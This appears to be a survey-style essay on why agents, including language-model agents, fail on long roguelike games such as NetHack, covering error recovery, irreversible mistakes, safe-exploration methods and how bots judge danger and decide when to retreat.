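There is good evidence that errors cluster and that longer tasks can make individual steps harder, but there is no agreement on how the hazard changes over a typical task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks as an open question.

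### Clean, contaminated and failed

A small model from Wang and colleagues makes the role of recovery explicit. At each step a run is in one of three states. It is clean if no error is in play, contaminated if an error is present but the run can still be saved, and failed if it cannot. Three probabilities govern the moves between them:

- A clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*, the error rate.
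- A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *r*, the recovery rate.
- A contaminated run fails for good with probability *b*, the collapse rate.

Otherwise the run stays as it is. Failure is an absorbing state, like death under permadeath. The share of runs in each state after one more step is

clean = old clean × (1 − *q*) + old contaminated × *r*

contaminated = old clean × *q* + old contaminated × (1 − *r* − *b*)

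failed = old failed + old contaminated × *b*

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an error rate of 3% and a collapse rate of 5%, which are example values rather than measurements. If the recovery rate is 25% and every run starts clean, 97% of runs are clean and 3% are contaminated after one step. In the second step, new errors contaminate 2.91% of all runs, while a quarter of the contaminated runs, or 0.75% of the total, recover. That leaves 94.84% clean, 5.01% contaminated and 0.15% failed. After 100 steps, 64% of runs survive, compared with 11% without recovery.

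| Recovery rate per step | Share of errors that end in failure | Average steps before failure | Chance of surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 53 | 11% |
| 5% | 50% | 87 | 31% |
| 10% | 33% | 120 | 44% |
| 25% | 17% | 220 | 64% |
| 50% | 9% | 387 | 77% |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row, but the probability that it collapses before it recovers, *b* / (*b* + *r*), changes. Increasing the recovery rate from 0 to 5% raises survival from 11% to 31%. Without any recovery, the agent would have to halve its error rate to survive as often.

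In the model, the hazard can also rise when nothing about the agent changes. Only contaminated runs can fail, so the hazard at each step is the collapse rate times the share of surviving runs that are contaminated. That share starts at zero and grows. With no recovery, the hazard climbs towards 3% per step, but with a recovery rate of 25% it levels off at about 0.46%.

In a NetHack game of 20,000 decisions, an agent that makes an error in 1% of them must recover from about 288 of every 289 errors to have an even chance of surviving.

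### What game records show

The human NetHack games that Hambro and colleagues collected allow a rough check on whether the risk of death per turn changes during a real game. The earlier estimate of one death per 5,400 turns covers play up to the median game length of 3,766 turns. People won 1.5% of all games, which is 3% of the games that lasted longer than the median. If a win takes 37,140 turns and every loss is a death, this implies one death per 9,500 turns after turn 3,766. Deaths were probably even rarer than that, because some games that ended in death also lasted beyond turn 37,140.

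On average, then, the later part of a human game was less deadly than the start. This may be partly because characters grow stronger. But Zhao's objection applies here too. Weak players die early and strong ones remain, so the average hazard would fall even if no individual character became safer. The records also mix different kinds of character, some much more fragile than others.

An average also hides sudden jumps in danger. A character that has cleared the levels it knows can walk for thousands of turns in little danger, then take a staircase and meet monsters it has never fought. A long safe stretch, as in AutoAscend's long games near the surface, is evidence only about the places where the character spent it.

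Testing for a falling hazard would be easier in NetHack than in METR's tasks, because every game begins the same way, however long it lasts, and the game records the turn of death. Researchers could run one agent many times on each of several hundred seeds and count the games in which it is still alive at turns 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. Using one agent would remove differences in skill, and repeating the seeds would show how much of the remaining variation comes from differences in dungeon difficulty. The main obstacle is the cost of running enough games, because a good estimate of a small hazard needs many deaths.

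### What other tasks suggest about roguelikes

One mistake can lead to another by worsening the state of the game or by affecting the agent's later reasoning. A character that loses half its hit points in a needless fight has less room for error in the next one, even if the agent judges that fight perfectly well. In the three-state model, the wounded character is contaminated, and resting undisturbed makes it clean again. The status line shows the damage at once, much as a failing test does for a software agent, so the agent has a good chance of noticing the problem.

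One mistake can also lead to another through the agent's records, and this link is harder to see. Suppose an agent prays when it is nearly dead, recovers, and later loses the record of having prayed. The character may show no sign of a problem for hundreds of turns, until its hit points run low and the agent prays again too soon. Similarly, if an agent wrongly notes that a certain potion heals, the error may go unnoticed until the character is close to death and the agent relies on that potion.

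Errors like these fit the three-state model poorly because their collapse rate varies, from close to zero while the character is safe to very high in an emergency. Their recovery rate is low if agents rarely catch mistakes that produce no visible sign, as in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

Forgetting is a plausible danger, given evidence from other long tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents on web, operating-system, database and robot-manipulation tasks, and lengthened some of the tasks step by step. As the tasks grew, planning errors and forgotten constraints became the main causes of failure. An AI judge classified most of the failures, though it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 40 runs.

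Anyone designing a harness for a long game has to decide how much of the past to show the model, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns stopped old errors from causing new ones. Mittal found that trimming the history made long tasks harder. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by half with a trimmed history, but by about 36% with the full history. Khanal and colleagues found that adding a memory system did not improve long-task performance for any of the ten models they tested, and made it worse for some.

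These findings are compatible if the effect of cutting old text depends on which information remains. Keeping a running total requires only the latest figure, so almost everything older can be dropped. In NetHack, however, a fact from turn 500, such as which altar is safe or when the character last prayed, can decide a fight on turn 30,000. A harness that drops old text will lose some of those facts, and one that keeps a summary may preserve a mistake long after the evidence against it is gone. Checking important notes against the game before relying on them would raise the recovery rate, and often takes no game time, as when the agent looks at the inventory or the map overview.

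## Which mistakes cannot be undone?

Irreversible mistakes in NetHack differ mainly in how long the character lives afterwards, from zero to tens of thousands of turns. The longer the character survives, the harder it is to learn from the mistake.

### From instant death to a missing blindfold

In NetHack, a character who touches a cockatrice with bare skin immediately turns to stone, regardless of hit points. Players call this an instadeath, which NetHackWiki's *Instadeath* defines as a death that takes no game time and allows no intervention. The corpse is as deadly as the living animal, according to NetHackWiki's *Cockatrice*. A character without gloves dies by picking it up, or by walking onto its square while blind, because a blind character feels the floor with its hands. A character with gloves can wield the corpse as a very powerful weapon, but falling into a pit while holding it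 is still fatal.

The cockatrice can also kill slowly. When its touch lands, it has a one-in-three chance of hissing, and a hiss normally has a one-in-ten chance of starting to turn the character to stone, so this happens on about one touch in 30. The character then has a few turns to eat a cure, such as a lizard corpse. If the agent touches the cockatrice, there is no time to eat a cure, and only a protection already in place can help, such as an amulet of life saving, which revives its wearer.

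An agent can lose control of its character by attacking a floating eye in melee. Each hit that doesn't kill the monster carries a two-in-three chance that its gaze paralyses the character. The floating eye looks like an easy kill because it never attacks and barely moves. NetHackWiki's *Floating eye* gives the length of the paralysis as the sum of several rolls of a 70-sided die, with one more roll than the monster's level. A floating eye normally starts at level 2, so the die is rolled three times, for an average of about 106 turns. Characters with a wisdom score of 12 or less also have a one-in-four chance of being paralysed for exactly 127 turns.

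Paralysis does no damage, so whether the character survives depends on what else is nearby. If other monsters have a 1% chance of killing the helpless character each turn, the character has a 34% chance of surviving 106 turns. In the three-state model, the run is contaminated and the recovery rate is zero until the paralysis ends, because the agent cannot act. Throwing a dagger would have avoided the paralysis, since only melee attacks trigger the gaze.

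**Slow attrition.** Starvation does not result from a single fatal turn. Suppose a character stays on the upper levels to avoid strong monsters and eats what it kills. When monsters become scarce, it eats its rations, and then it grows weak. A meal would still save it at any of these stages. It can no longer be saved once it has, say, 300 turns left and the nearest food is 400 turns away, but nothing on the screen shows this. Later, the character begins to faint, and the agent loses control of it.

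Praying too early can have the same delayed effect. An agent that prays over a minor problem may have no remedy left when it is about to starve, and if it prays anyway, its god may kill it.

**Missing protection.** Medusa, who guards the way down on one of the deeper levels, turns any character who sees her to stone. NetHackWiki's *Gaze attack* recommends going in blind, which a character can do by wearing a blindfold. Yellow dragon scale armour also works because it gives resistance to stoning. Suppose a character finds a blindfold on turn 3,000, leaves it on the floor to save weight, and meets Medusa on turn 20,000 with no other protection. The game would record Medusa as the cause of death, with no entry for the blindfold.

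### Why a missing protection is hard to trace

When a character dies from touching a cockatrice, the fatal mistake is the last command in the log. A death from lacking a blindfold is harder to trace, because the mistake was failing to get one 17,000 turns earlier, and the log records only that the character kept walking.

Many decisions also contribute to the death. If a character has three later opportunities to find other protection, each with a 50% chance of success, leaving the blindfold behind leads to an unprotected meeting with Medusa only one time in eight. Passing up any one of those opportunities looks harmless, and so does going downstairs without checking what is missing. Many characters that skip the blindfold die of something else before meeting Medusa, so their games contain no evidence that it mattered.

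A direct test would replay the game from turn 3,000 with and without the blindfold. But later events would differ between replays, so one pair would prove little. If leaving the blindfold behind raised the chance of death from 40% to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 replays of each version to detect the difference reliably, while an agent in a real game gets only one attempt. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem of assigning credit and blame over long spans as unsolved for agents trained by trial and error.

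### Alive but unable to win

Some mistakes leave the character alive and end its chances all the same. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. Write *P*(win | *s*, *π*) for the probability that a character in state *s* goes on to win if the player follows policy *π*. A state *s* is a dead end if the character is alive and

*P*(win | *s*, *π*) = 0 for every policy *π*

The definition is strict because "every policy" includes reckless ones that happen to guess right. A paralysed character surrounded by soldier ants still has a tiny chance of winning, since the ants might all miss, so it is not in a dead end.

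A NetHack game can become unwinnable, though players generally believe that every game starts out winnable. Most of the cases in NetHackWiki's *Unwinnable* involve the Quest, a side branch where the character must get the Bell of Opening to reach the Amulet later. The character first needs permission from a quest leader. A character with a record of bad conduct who sacrifices at another god's altar may convert to that god, and the leader will then refuse permission permanently, although certain magical items get around this in some cases. In version 3.6, which the NetHack Learning Environment uses, permission is also lost for good if the leader dies before granting it. The wiki describes a later version in which killing the leader opens the Quest but carries a heavy luck penalty. A dropped connection can also make a game unwinnable if it forces a save after the character has offered the Amulet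 but before the character ascends.

A character in one of these positions may be healthy, well armed and able to live for another 30,000 turns.

A death can make a game unwinnable even when the player is allowed to continue. Affine Layer's *Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?*, updated in April 2026, describes a run of Zork I, a text adventure about collecting 20 treasures. The tester gave OpenAI's gpt-5.4-pro the game's manual, a map and a guide to winning. The model died early, but death is not permanent in Zork, so it played on and got almost to the end. By the tester's account, the 10 points it lost by dying made it impossible to get the in-game map needed to finish.

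This was a single run, so it cannot show how often the model makes such mistakes. The tester thought the model would probably win with more attempts. A much weaker model in the same test, gpt-4o-mini, dropped its lantern just before going through a one-way trap door and spent the rest of its run waiting below. This mistake resembles the abandoned blindfold, but its consequences were immediate.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

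Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, usually relies on an assumption that permadeath breaks. The assumption is ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Informally, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put it, any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They point out that a robot helicopter cannot recover from a crash by itself, and they propose a rule for exploring anyway. If someone recalls the agent at any time, it must be able to get back to a home state with at least a chosen probability *δ*:

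average probability of getting home from the point of recall ≥ *δ*

The average covers both chance events on the journey and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. The agent must use the same return plan in every world it considers possible. Suppose a one-way door leads to a room with two exits. One exit leads home, the other is a trap, and the agent has no idea which is which. A safe route exists, but any plan made now has only a 50% chance of following it, so a *δ* of 0.9 rules out the door.

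Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy meets the rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large problems. They used a stricter condition that is easier to check. It rules out some safe exploration but never permits a policy that breaks the rule. In simulations that included exploring Martian terrain, their agent explored better than standard methods, which kept getting stuck.

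To use the rule, a player needs a sound prior belief about places it hasn't visited. A first-time NetHack player, for example, has no basis for estimating its chance of returning from the next level. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reduces the computation, but its agent must start from a set of points already known to be safe.

NetHack also has no exact home state to return to, because the turn counter never goes back and eaten food is gone. "Home" would have to mean something looser, such as standing on an up staircase with full hit points. Even under that definition, an agent that always required a return route could never win, because winning requires the character to leave the dungeon for the Elemental Planes, with no way back.

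### Learning where the dead ends are

In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) try to keep the agent out of dead ends, but do not require that it can always go back. They had noticed that training takes extremely long when dead ends are common and the reward is far away, as on a narrow bridge. They therefore limit how often the agent may try a risky action: if the action leads to a dead end or immediate failure with probability at least *λ*, the agent may choose it with probability at most 1 − *λ*. For example, if an action has an 80% chance of ruining the run, the agent may choose it at most 20% of the time.

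Since nobody hands the agent a list of dead ends, it learns a second value function alongside the usual one. Failure earns −1 and everything else earns 0, so the learned value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is minus the lowest achievable probability of failure after taking action *a* in state *s*. The limit then becomes

probability of choosing *a* in *s* ≤ 1 + *Q*(*s*, *a*)

This makes training more efficient, but it is far too weak to keep a NetHack character alive. An action with a 1% risk of death can still be chosen 99% of the time, and an agent that takes that risk at every dangerous decision will rarely survive a whole game.

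The method also needs failures to learn from. In a follow-up, *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) trained on past records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and looked for conditions from which no treatment could save the patient. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died had reduced the chance of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. An agent could learn from NetHack's many recorded human games in the same way, but a first-time player has no such records, and a trained agent must still recognise a familiar danger in a level it has never seen.

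Dead ends are also harder to detect when failure comes long after the mistake. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) assumes that failure follows within *H* steps of entering a dead end. Its method discounts failure by a factor *γ* for each step of delay, so the estimated risk of a dead end is at least *γ*^(*H* − 1), while that of a safe state can be zero. If *γ* is 0.99 and *H* is 10, the minimum is 0.91, which is easy to distinguish from zero. If *H* is 10,000, the minimum is about 2 × 10^−44, which is too small for any learned estimate to distinguish from zero, so a character barred from the Quest on turn 8,000 would look safe.

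### Learning what can be reversed

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues identify irreversible actions without waiting for a failure. They train a model to put randomly chosen pairs of events from an agent's experience in chronological order. If a vase is sometimes on the left before it is on the right and sometimes after, the model can't predict which position came first, so moving the vase is probably reversible. If the vase is always whole before it is broken, the model learns the order easily, and breaking the vase is probably irreversible. The agent can then avoid actions that score as irreversible, without anyone labelling them.

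The comparison requires many runs. A first-time player has seen most events only once, so nearly every pair has appeared in only one order and nearly everything looks irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the estimator judges events within a fixed time window, so it can miss a slower reversal, and that a single threshold for blocking actions has to suit every situation and needs retuning for each environment. Its proposed alternative includes an explicit rollback, which is not allowed under permadeath. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar classifier to decide when an agent should ask for outside help, but in a roguelike nobody can rescue a dead character.

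Irreversible actions can also be useful. Gaining a level, killing a dangerous monster and eating a ration are all hard or impossible to reverse, and a winning run includes many such steps. Leaving a blindfold on the floor can later prove fatal, but it is reversible for a long time because the character can walk back and pick it up. A check that blocks irreversible actions would therefore allow this mistake and might block several actions that would have saved the character.

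A language model starts its first game better prepared than the learners in these studies, because its training text describes cockatrices and Medusa. This general knowledge is enough to avoid the floating eye, but it does not include what this particular character lacks or whether this dungeon contains another blindfold.

### How agents died in 2021 and 2024

The most detailed counts of how NetHack agents die come from the 2021 competition, before language models played the game with any success. Hambro and colleagues analysed up to 12,288 games for each leading entry. The three best entries were all hand-written bots, led by AutoAscend.

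| How the game ended | AutoAscend | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bot quit | 34% | 44% | 16% |
| Starvation | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| Any ending while fainted from lack of food | 32% | 18% | 29% |

The rows overlap because the game records what killed a character separately from the condition it was in. Hunger is the recorded killer in only 5% of AutoAscend's games, but at least another 27% ended for some other reason while the character was unconscious from hunger. If a jackal kills a character that has fainted, the game lists the jackal as the killer, even though the food shortage began hundreds of turns earlier.

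AutoAscend's characters fainted in 93% of games, partly by design. The bot ate fresh corpses first and rations next, and prayed about hunger only when the character was fainting and at least 500 turns had passed since the last prayer. In 204 games, an angry god killed the character. Hambro and colleagues also blame the fainting on keeping weak characters on the top level, where food ran short.

The monsters that killed the bots most often were among the weakest in the game, including jackals, giant bats and sewer rats. Cockatrices and Medusa were not among the leading causes of death for any entry, but few characters lived long enough or went deep enough to meet them, so this does not show that the bots handled them well.

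Changes in the causes of death need the same caution, since one cause's share of deaths can fall simply because agents die of something else first. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) reports that as training went on, starvation and traps became less prominent causes of death, while gnome lords and even mind flayers became more prominent. Küttler and colleagues attribute this to agents starting to fight and go deeper, so that monsters killed them before hunger could.

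Early evidence on language models comes from *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024). Its agent, NetPlay, used GPT-4 Turbo to choose among ready-made skills such as exploring a level or picking up an item. In 20 games without advice, the most common ending was a timeout, triggered when ten model calls passed without the game clock moving. The next most common causes were eating rotten corpses, fighting at low health and being overwhelmed by enemies.

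Many timeouts began when a peaceful monster, such as a shopkeeper, blocked the agent's path. The game prompted the agent to confirm that it wanted to attack, the agent declined, and then it tried to walk through the monster again. The character was still alive, and a different policy could have walked around the monster, but this agent repeated the same move until the run timed out.

Jeurissen and colleagues then gave the agent a guide that warned about these mistakes and told it to stay on the first two levels until it was stronger. In ten more games it survived an average of 2,627 turns, up from 1,292. It ate fresh corpses and prayed when hungry or badly hurt. But now it often starved, because the upper levels, where the guide had told it to stay, didn't have enough food. Its other games ended in timeouts or in combat.

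Jeurissen and colleagues list these causes but don't say how many games each one ended. The counts from the 2021 competition cover only the four most common endings for each bot, which account for less than half of AutoAscend's games. BALROG's progression score does not record how a character died. There are no comparable counts over many games for the language models of 2025 and 2026.

All of these records also identify the final blow but not when the character could last have been saved or which protection it lacked, so the share of deaths that began with a much earlier omission is unknown. For each death, a useful log would list the killer, the character's condition, its missing protections and the last turn on which a strong player could have saved it.

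## How do agents judge danger and decide when to retreat?

Strong players often survive by leaving dangerous fights early or avoiding them altogether. To do the same, an agent has to estimate how likely a fight is to kill the character and how much the character would lose by leaving.

### When a retreat is worth its cost

Retreat is right when the lives it saves, valued by what those characters still stand to win, outweigh its cost. Write *F* for the probability of dying if the character fights and *R* for the probability of dying if it retreats. Let *V* be the chance of winning the game for a character that survives the fight, and let *c* be how much lower that chance is after a successful retreat. A dead character cannot win, so fighting gives an overall chance of (1 − *F*) × *V*, and retreating gives (1 − *R*) × (*V* − *c*). Retreat is better if

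(*F* − *R*) × *V* > (1 − *R*) × *c*

The left side is the share of games that retreating saves by preventing a death, and the right side is the share that retreating loses among characters that get away.

Retreating can set the character back in many ways, all counted in *c*. The character may lose ground, eat food while it rests, or use up an escape item. It also misses the experience it would have gained from the fight, and the monster is still there.

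Suppose a fight carries a 16% risk of death and a retreat carries 2%, and a character that survives the fight has a 50% chance of winning the game. Fighting then gives a 42% overall chance of winning. Retreating is better if a character that survives the retreat still has more than about a 43% chance of winning. If the only food on the level lies behind the monster, and retreating would cut the chance of winning to 10%, the character should fight.

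An agent can be too cautious. When Jeurissen and colleagues told one to stay on the upper levels, it often starved.

### Why average damage is the wrong guide

Suppose a character with 12 hit points faces two rounds against one monster. Each round, the monster has a 60% chance of hitting for 1 to 10 points of damage, with every value equally likely. The average hit does 5.5 points, so the expected damage over both rounds is 2 × 0.6 × 5.5 = 6.6, just over half of the character's hit points. An agent that compares expected damage with hit points will stay.

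The character dies if both attacks hit and together do at least 12 points of damage. Both hit 36% of the time. Of the 100 equally likely pairs of damage values, 45 add up to 12 or more, so the chance of death is 0.36 × 0.45, or about 16%. A character that enters each such fight with 12 hit points has a 17% chance of surviving ten of them, and its chance of surviving four is just under one half.

| Hit points at the start | Chance of dying in two rounds | Chance of surviving ten such fights |
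|---|---|---|
| 6 | 56% | 0.02% |
| 8 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 28% | 4% |
| 12 | 16% | 17% |
| 16 | 5% | 57% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 96% |
| 21 or more | 0% | 100% |

The expected damage is 6.6 in every row, but four extra hit points cut the risk from 16% to 5%. A character that retreats, rests until it has 21 hit points and then returns cannot lose this fight.

Ranking monsters by average damage can even put them in the wrong order. A monster that always hits for 3 or 4 points averages 7 over two rounds but can do at most 8, so it is harmless to this character for now. A monster that hits one time in twenty for 60 points averages only 6 over two rounds, but it kills the character in 10% of fights, and would do so even if the character had 50 hit points. An agent that ranked all three monsters this way would rate the harmless one as the most dangerous.

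### Leaving while there is still time

In the 12-point example, no single hit can do 12 points, so all the danger is in the second round. The character can take the first attack, see how much damage it did, and then decide whether to retreat.

Suppose a character can leave a fight without being attacked again. If it leaves whenever it has 10 or fewer hit points, it never dies, but it abandons 54% of its fights. If it waits until it has 5 or fewer, it abandons only 24% but dies in 5.4%. In those fatal fights, the first hit leaves it with 6 to 10 hit points, too many to trigger a retreat, and the second kills it.

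The lower threshold matters in NetHack because the game counts 5 or fewer hit points as trouble serious enough to pray about. Prayer is an unusually good escape because the character needs no spare hit points to get through it. According to NetHackWiki, the character is helpless for the three turns that prayer takes, but a successful prayer protects against almost all harm during that time. The wait before the next safe prayer can be long, however, so the wiki warns beginners not to depend on it. Even when prayer is available, an agent that plans to pray at 5 hit points never gets the chance in 5.4% of fights.

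Most other exits expose the character to further attacks. A faster monster keeps hitting a character that walks away, and some monsters follow it up or down the stairs. If leaving costs one more attack, then leaving after the first round of the example is exactly as dangerous as staying for the second. A character with 5 hit points left would die 36% of the time either way. To be sure of getting out alive, it needs

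hit points > largest possible damage per attack × number of attacks on the way out

For this monster, that means at least 11 hit points if it gets one attack before the character escapes, and at least 21 if it gets two. If the warning comes when the character is nearly dead, only prayer or an escape item can still help.

NetHack Wiki's *Things To Do If You're Going to Die Next Turn*, a page of advice from players, starts its list of remedies with engraving "Elbereth", praying and using an escape item. It then lists more desperate measures, such as digging through the floor, which may drop the character into something worse. The page also tells players to look for strategic causes. In its example, a player blames a soldier ant for a death that really came from carrying too much junk, which slows the character down, and from wearing bad armour. A slow character takes more attacks while retreating,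 so it has to retreat with more hit points left.

### Programs that calculate danger

A program can estimate the risk of death by simulating the fight many times. *Probability of dying on the next turn*, a post on the forum of the roguelike Dungeon Crawl, proposes that the game do this whenever monsters are on the screen. The game would simulate the player's chosen action 10,000 times and report how often the character dies.

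According to the forum post, the full calculation is hard because monsters' attacks combine. One monster may torment the character, removing a large part of its hit points, and another may then kill it. The proposal leaves out torment, hexes and similar effects, which are among the best reasons to retreat, so its answer is only a lower bound on the danger.

If none of 10,000 trials ends in death, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.03%. That is precise enough for a few hundred dangerous decisions, since a character that took a 0.03% risk 300 times would survive 91% of the time. It is not precise enough for every turn, since a character that took the same risk on each of 37,140 turns would survive about once in 70,000 games.

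The other limit is that the estimate covers only the next turn. In the 12-point example, the chance of dying on the next turn is zero when the fight begins, but 54% after a first hit of 10 points. An agent that looked only one turn ahead would see no reason to leave until leaving had become dangerous, so the simulation has to cover at least as many turns as an escape would take.

Simulation also requires knowing what each monster can do. Another Dungeon Crawl thread, *Lua scripted "bots"*, describes a bot that learns this from experience. For each kind of monster, it records how many turns the monster has been in view and how much damage the character took during those turns, with separate totals for melee and ranged damage. The bot's author admits that some of the damage may have come from other monsters but considers the figures good enough.

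The sloppiness may even help with a monster like NetHack's floating eye. The eye does no damage itself, so an exact record would rate it as harmless, but a record that also counted the bites of jackals around a paralysed character would rate it as dangerous. A record of damage per turn is still an average, though, with the weakness described above, and it would not include instant deaths, such as the one from touching a cockatrice.

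### The Angband Borg

Angband is a long roguelike descended from Moria, and its best-known automatic player is the Borg. Ben Harrison, who maintained the game, wrote the Borg as part of an upgrade to the game. In *Angbang 2.7.6*, a post to an online discussion group, Harrison (1995) described it as unofficial and "cute to watch", and invited others to publish their own versions. Harrison also wanted to reduce the Borg's cheating so that it would eventually play with exactly the information a person has. The Borg is still part of the game, and it is capable enough that its settings include what to do after it wins.

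The Borg estimates the danger of a square as the number of hit points nearby monsters could take from the character there over a given number of turns, and compares this with the character's current hit points. Because the estimate depends on the square as well as the monsters, the Borg can also compare positions. Four jackals can bite at once in an open room, but only one can reach the character from the front in a corridor, so stepping back into a corridor may cut the danger by three quarters while the fight continues.

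Angband's *Borg*, the current manual, lists commands that display these estimates. One shows the danger of a selected square, another shows the "fear levels" at the character's location, and a map view marks areas to avoid and how dangerous each one is. A verbose mode prints the danger assessment and the choice of action during play. After a death, a person watching can therefore check whether the Borg failed to detect the danger or detected it and stayed.

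Two settings change how much danger the Borg accepts, though a careful Borg and a risky one can still rate a square as equally dangerous. One setting, borg_plays_risky, makes it descend faster and fight more aggressively. The other forces it to kill unique monsters, which are named and often powerful, before it goes deeper.

Some versions also limited how deep the Borg could go based on how strong it was. One rule from the 1990s stopped it from going below a dungeon level equal to 3/40 of its maximum hit points, so a character with 400 hit points could go no deeper than level 30. Such a rule is crude because it ignores the character's resistances and speed, but it applies before any monster has appeared, when turning back is still easy.

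### How AutoAscend decides to fight, flee or pray

AutoAscend, which won the 2021 competition, uses a collection of strategies rather than a single number for danger. According to its published documentation, *AutoAscend*, each strategy consists of a condition for starting and a behaviour to carry out, and one strategy can interrupt another.

The bot's team told Hambro and colleagues that the bot switches from exploring a level to fighting when it detects a monster, and from fighting to emergency healing when the character is in trouble. It heals with potions, basic spells and prayer. The emergency rule overrides the others as soon as its condition holds, even if part of the level is still unexplored.

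Within a fight, the bot chooses from 34 options. Moving, striking, shooting and zapping a wand in each of eight directions make up 32 of them, and the other two are writing "Elbereth" and waiting. A formula scores each option, and the bot picks the one with the highest score. The damage figures used for the scores come from NetHack's code and the players' wiki. For wands whose rays bounce off walls, the bot calculates the possible paths and their probabilities. It does not strike certain monsters, such as the floating eye and the gas spore, which explodes when it dies.

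The bot flees when a step away from the monster scores higher than an attack, so it makes no separate decision to flee. Taking the stairs is not among the 34 options, so the combat formula alone can make the bot back away from a monster but not leave the level. The formula also scores one action at a time, while a retreat usually helps only after several steps. The first step of a ten-step walk to safety may therefore score lower than another attack.

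To improve on the formula, the team suggested replacing it with a model trained by trial and error on the same 34 options. Team RAPH's entry, the best in the competition to use a neural network, had done something similar. It followed hand-written rules for most of the game and switched to a trained network when a monster came close enough. The network could move or strike, shoot, wait, pray or write "Elbereth".

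| Action chosen by RAPH's network | Share of its steps |
|---|---|
| Move or strike | 66% |
| Shoot or throw | 21.6% |
| Wait | 11% |
| Write "Elbereth" | 0.3% |
| Pray | 0.1% |

The two purely defensive actions make up 0.4% of steps. This low share doesn't prove that the network was reckless, because prayer works only once in a long while and steps away from a monster are counted as moves, so the table doesn't show how often the network retreated. RAPH's median score was about a third of AutoAscend's, but the two bots differed in so many other ways that the gap is weak evidence of which one judged danger better.

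### What language models do in danger

Evidence on language models is thinner and mostly informal. In January 2026, eight months before the first recorded win, *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?* (Kenny, 2026) described experiments with a new harness called Glyphbox. The agents tended to rush down the stairs and react late when a character got into trouble. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better in one instance, when it noted that it should avoid a throne room, a chamber full of monsters that usually sleep until somebody walks in.

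Recognising a throne room and reacting in time to a losing fight take different abilities. Players' guides describe the dangers of throne rooms, so a model can know about them from its training text. Guides can't cover how many turns a particular character, with its current hit points, has left to escape a particular fight, so the agent has to work that out every turn from the numbers on the screen.

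Google described a related problem in its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, which played Pokémon, a game about collecting and training a team of creatures. When the team was low on health, the model's reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape, and its play got visibly worse. For long stretches, it stopped using its route-finding tool.

This observation does not come from a controlled test. A team is most likely to be low on health deep inside a difficult area, where the model might have played badly anyway. Losing a battle in Pokémon is also much less serious than death in a roguelike, because the team returns to a place where it can heal and the game continues.

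If agents do play worse at low health, though, the effect would be more harmful under permadeath. Suppose an escape takes three correct decisions in a row. At 95% accuracy per decision, the character escapes 86% of the time, and at 80%, only 51%. An agent whose play deteriorates at low health should therefore retreat earlier than the damage figures alone would justify, while it can still retreat properly. A harness could help by applying a fixed emergency rule, as AutoAscend does, so that the model doesn't have to make all the hardest decisions when it plays worst.

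An agent may also react late because it commits to several moves at once, rather than because it misjudges the danger. In the informal experiment *Playing Rogue with LLMs*, Anthropic's Claude models played the original Rogue by sending lists of commands. The instructions suggested three to eight commands at a time when the path was clear, and Claude Opus 4.6 often sent long lists. The write-up raises the concern that if a monster appeared on the third of eight steps to the left, the model would still take the other five, because it does not see the screen again until the list is finished.

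If the monster from the earlier example attacked on each of the five blind steps, a character with 12 hit points would die 72% of the time before the model could respond. The author proposes stopping the list as soon as something new appears on the screen. NetHack similarly interrupts its own long commands, such as a ten-turn search, if a hostile monster comes into view. But the game does not cancel separate commands that a harness has queued, so the harness has to do that itself.

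A harness that stops only when a new monster appears would not stop for one that was already on the screen when the list began. A safer harness would also stop whenever the character loses hit points.

### Does the goal reward caution?

Many agents have pursued goals other than winning the game. For some of those goals, the correct policy is to take risks that would be reckless if the agent were trying to win.

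Reinforcement learning usually makes a distant reward count for less than an immediate one. The discount factor, written *γ*, sets how much less:

present value = *γ*^*n* × reward after *n* steps

With a discount factor *γ* of 0.999, a reward 10,000 steps away is worth 0.999^10,000 of its full value, or about 0.005%. Suppose that reward is winning the game, and that the character is certain to win if it survives the next fight. A 16% risk of death then lowers the agent's expected return by 16% of 0.005%, which is less than one part in 100,000 of the reward for winning. If killing the monster gives at least one part in 100,000 of that reward, the agent should fight.

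An agent with a discount factor *γ* of 0.999 makes the same choices as one that does not discount but assumes that every step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the game at random. At that rate, hardly any game would last 37,140 steps, so the agent has little reason to protect a future it will almost certainly never reach. For a win 37,140 steps away to keep half its value, *γ* would have to be about 0.99998.

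An agent that discounts future rewards will still take some trouble to avoid death if rewards arrive steadily, for instance for each new part of the map. With a *γ* of 0.999, it loses the equivalent of about 1,000 steps of reward when it dies. But it will not spend 5,000 steps preparing for a monster it expects to meet 20,000 steps later.

RAPH's training method happens to lengthen this horizon. The team joined together only the parts of each game in which a hostile monster was in view. If a monster is in view for one step in ten, 1,000 steps of training cover 10,000 steps of play.

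### Scores that are indifferent to death

A language model that plays without further training has no such discount factor. However, a score that does not fall when the character dies, such as BALROG's progression score, can create a similar incentive.

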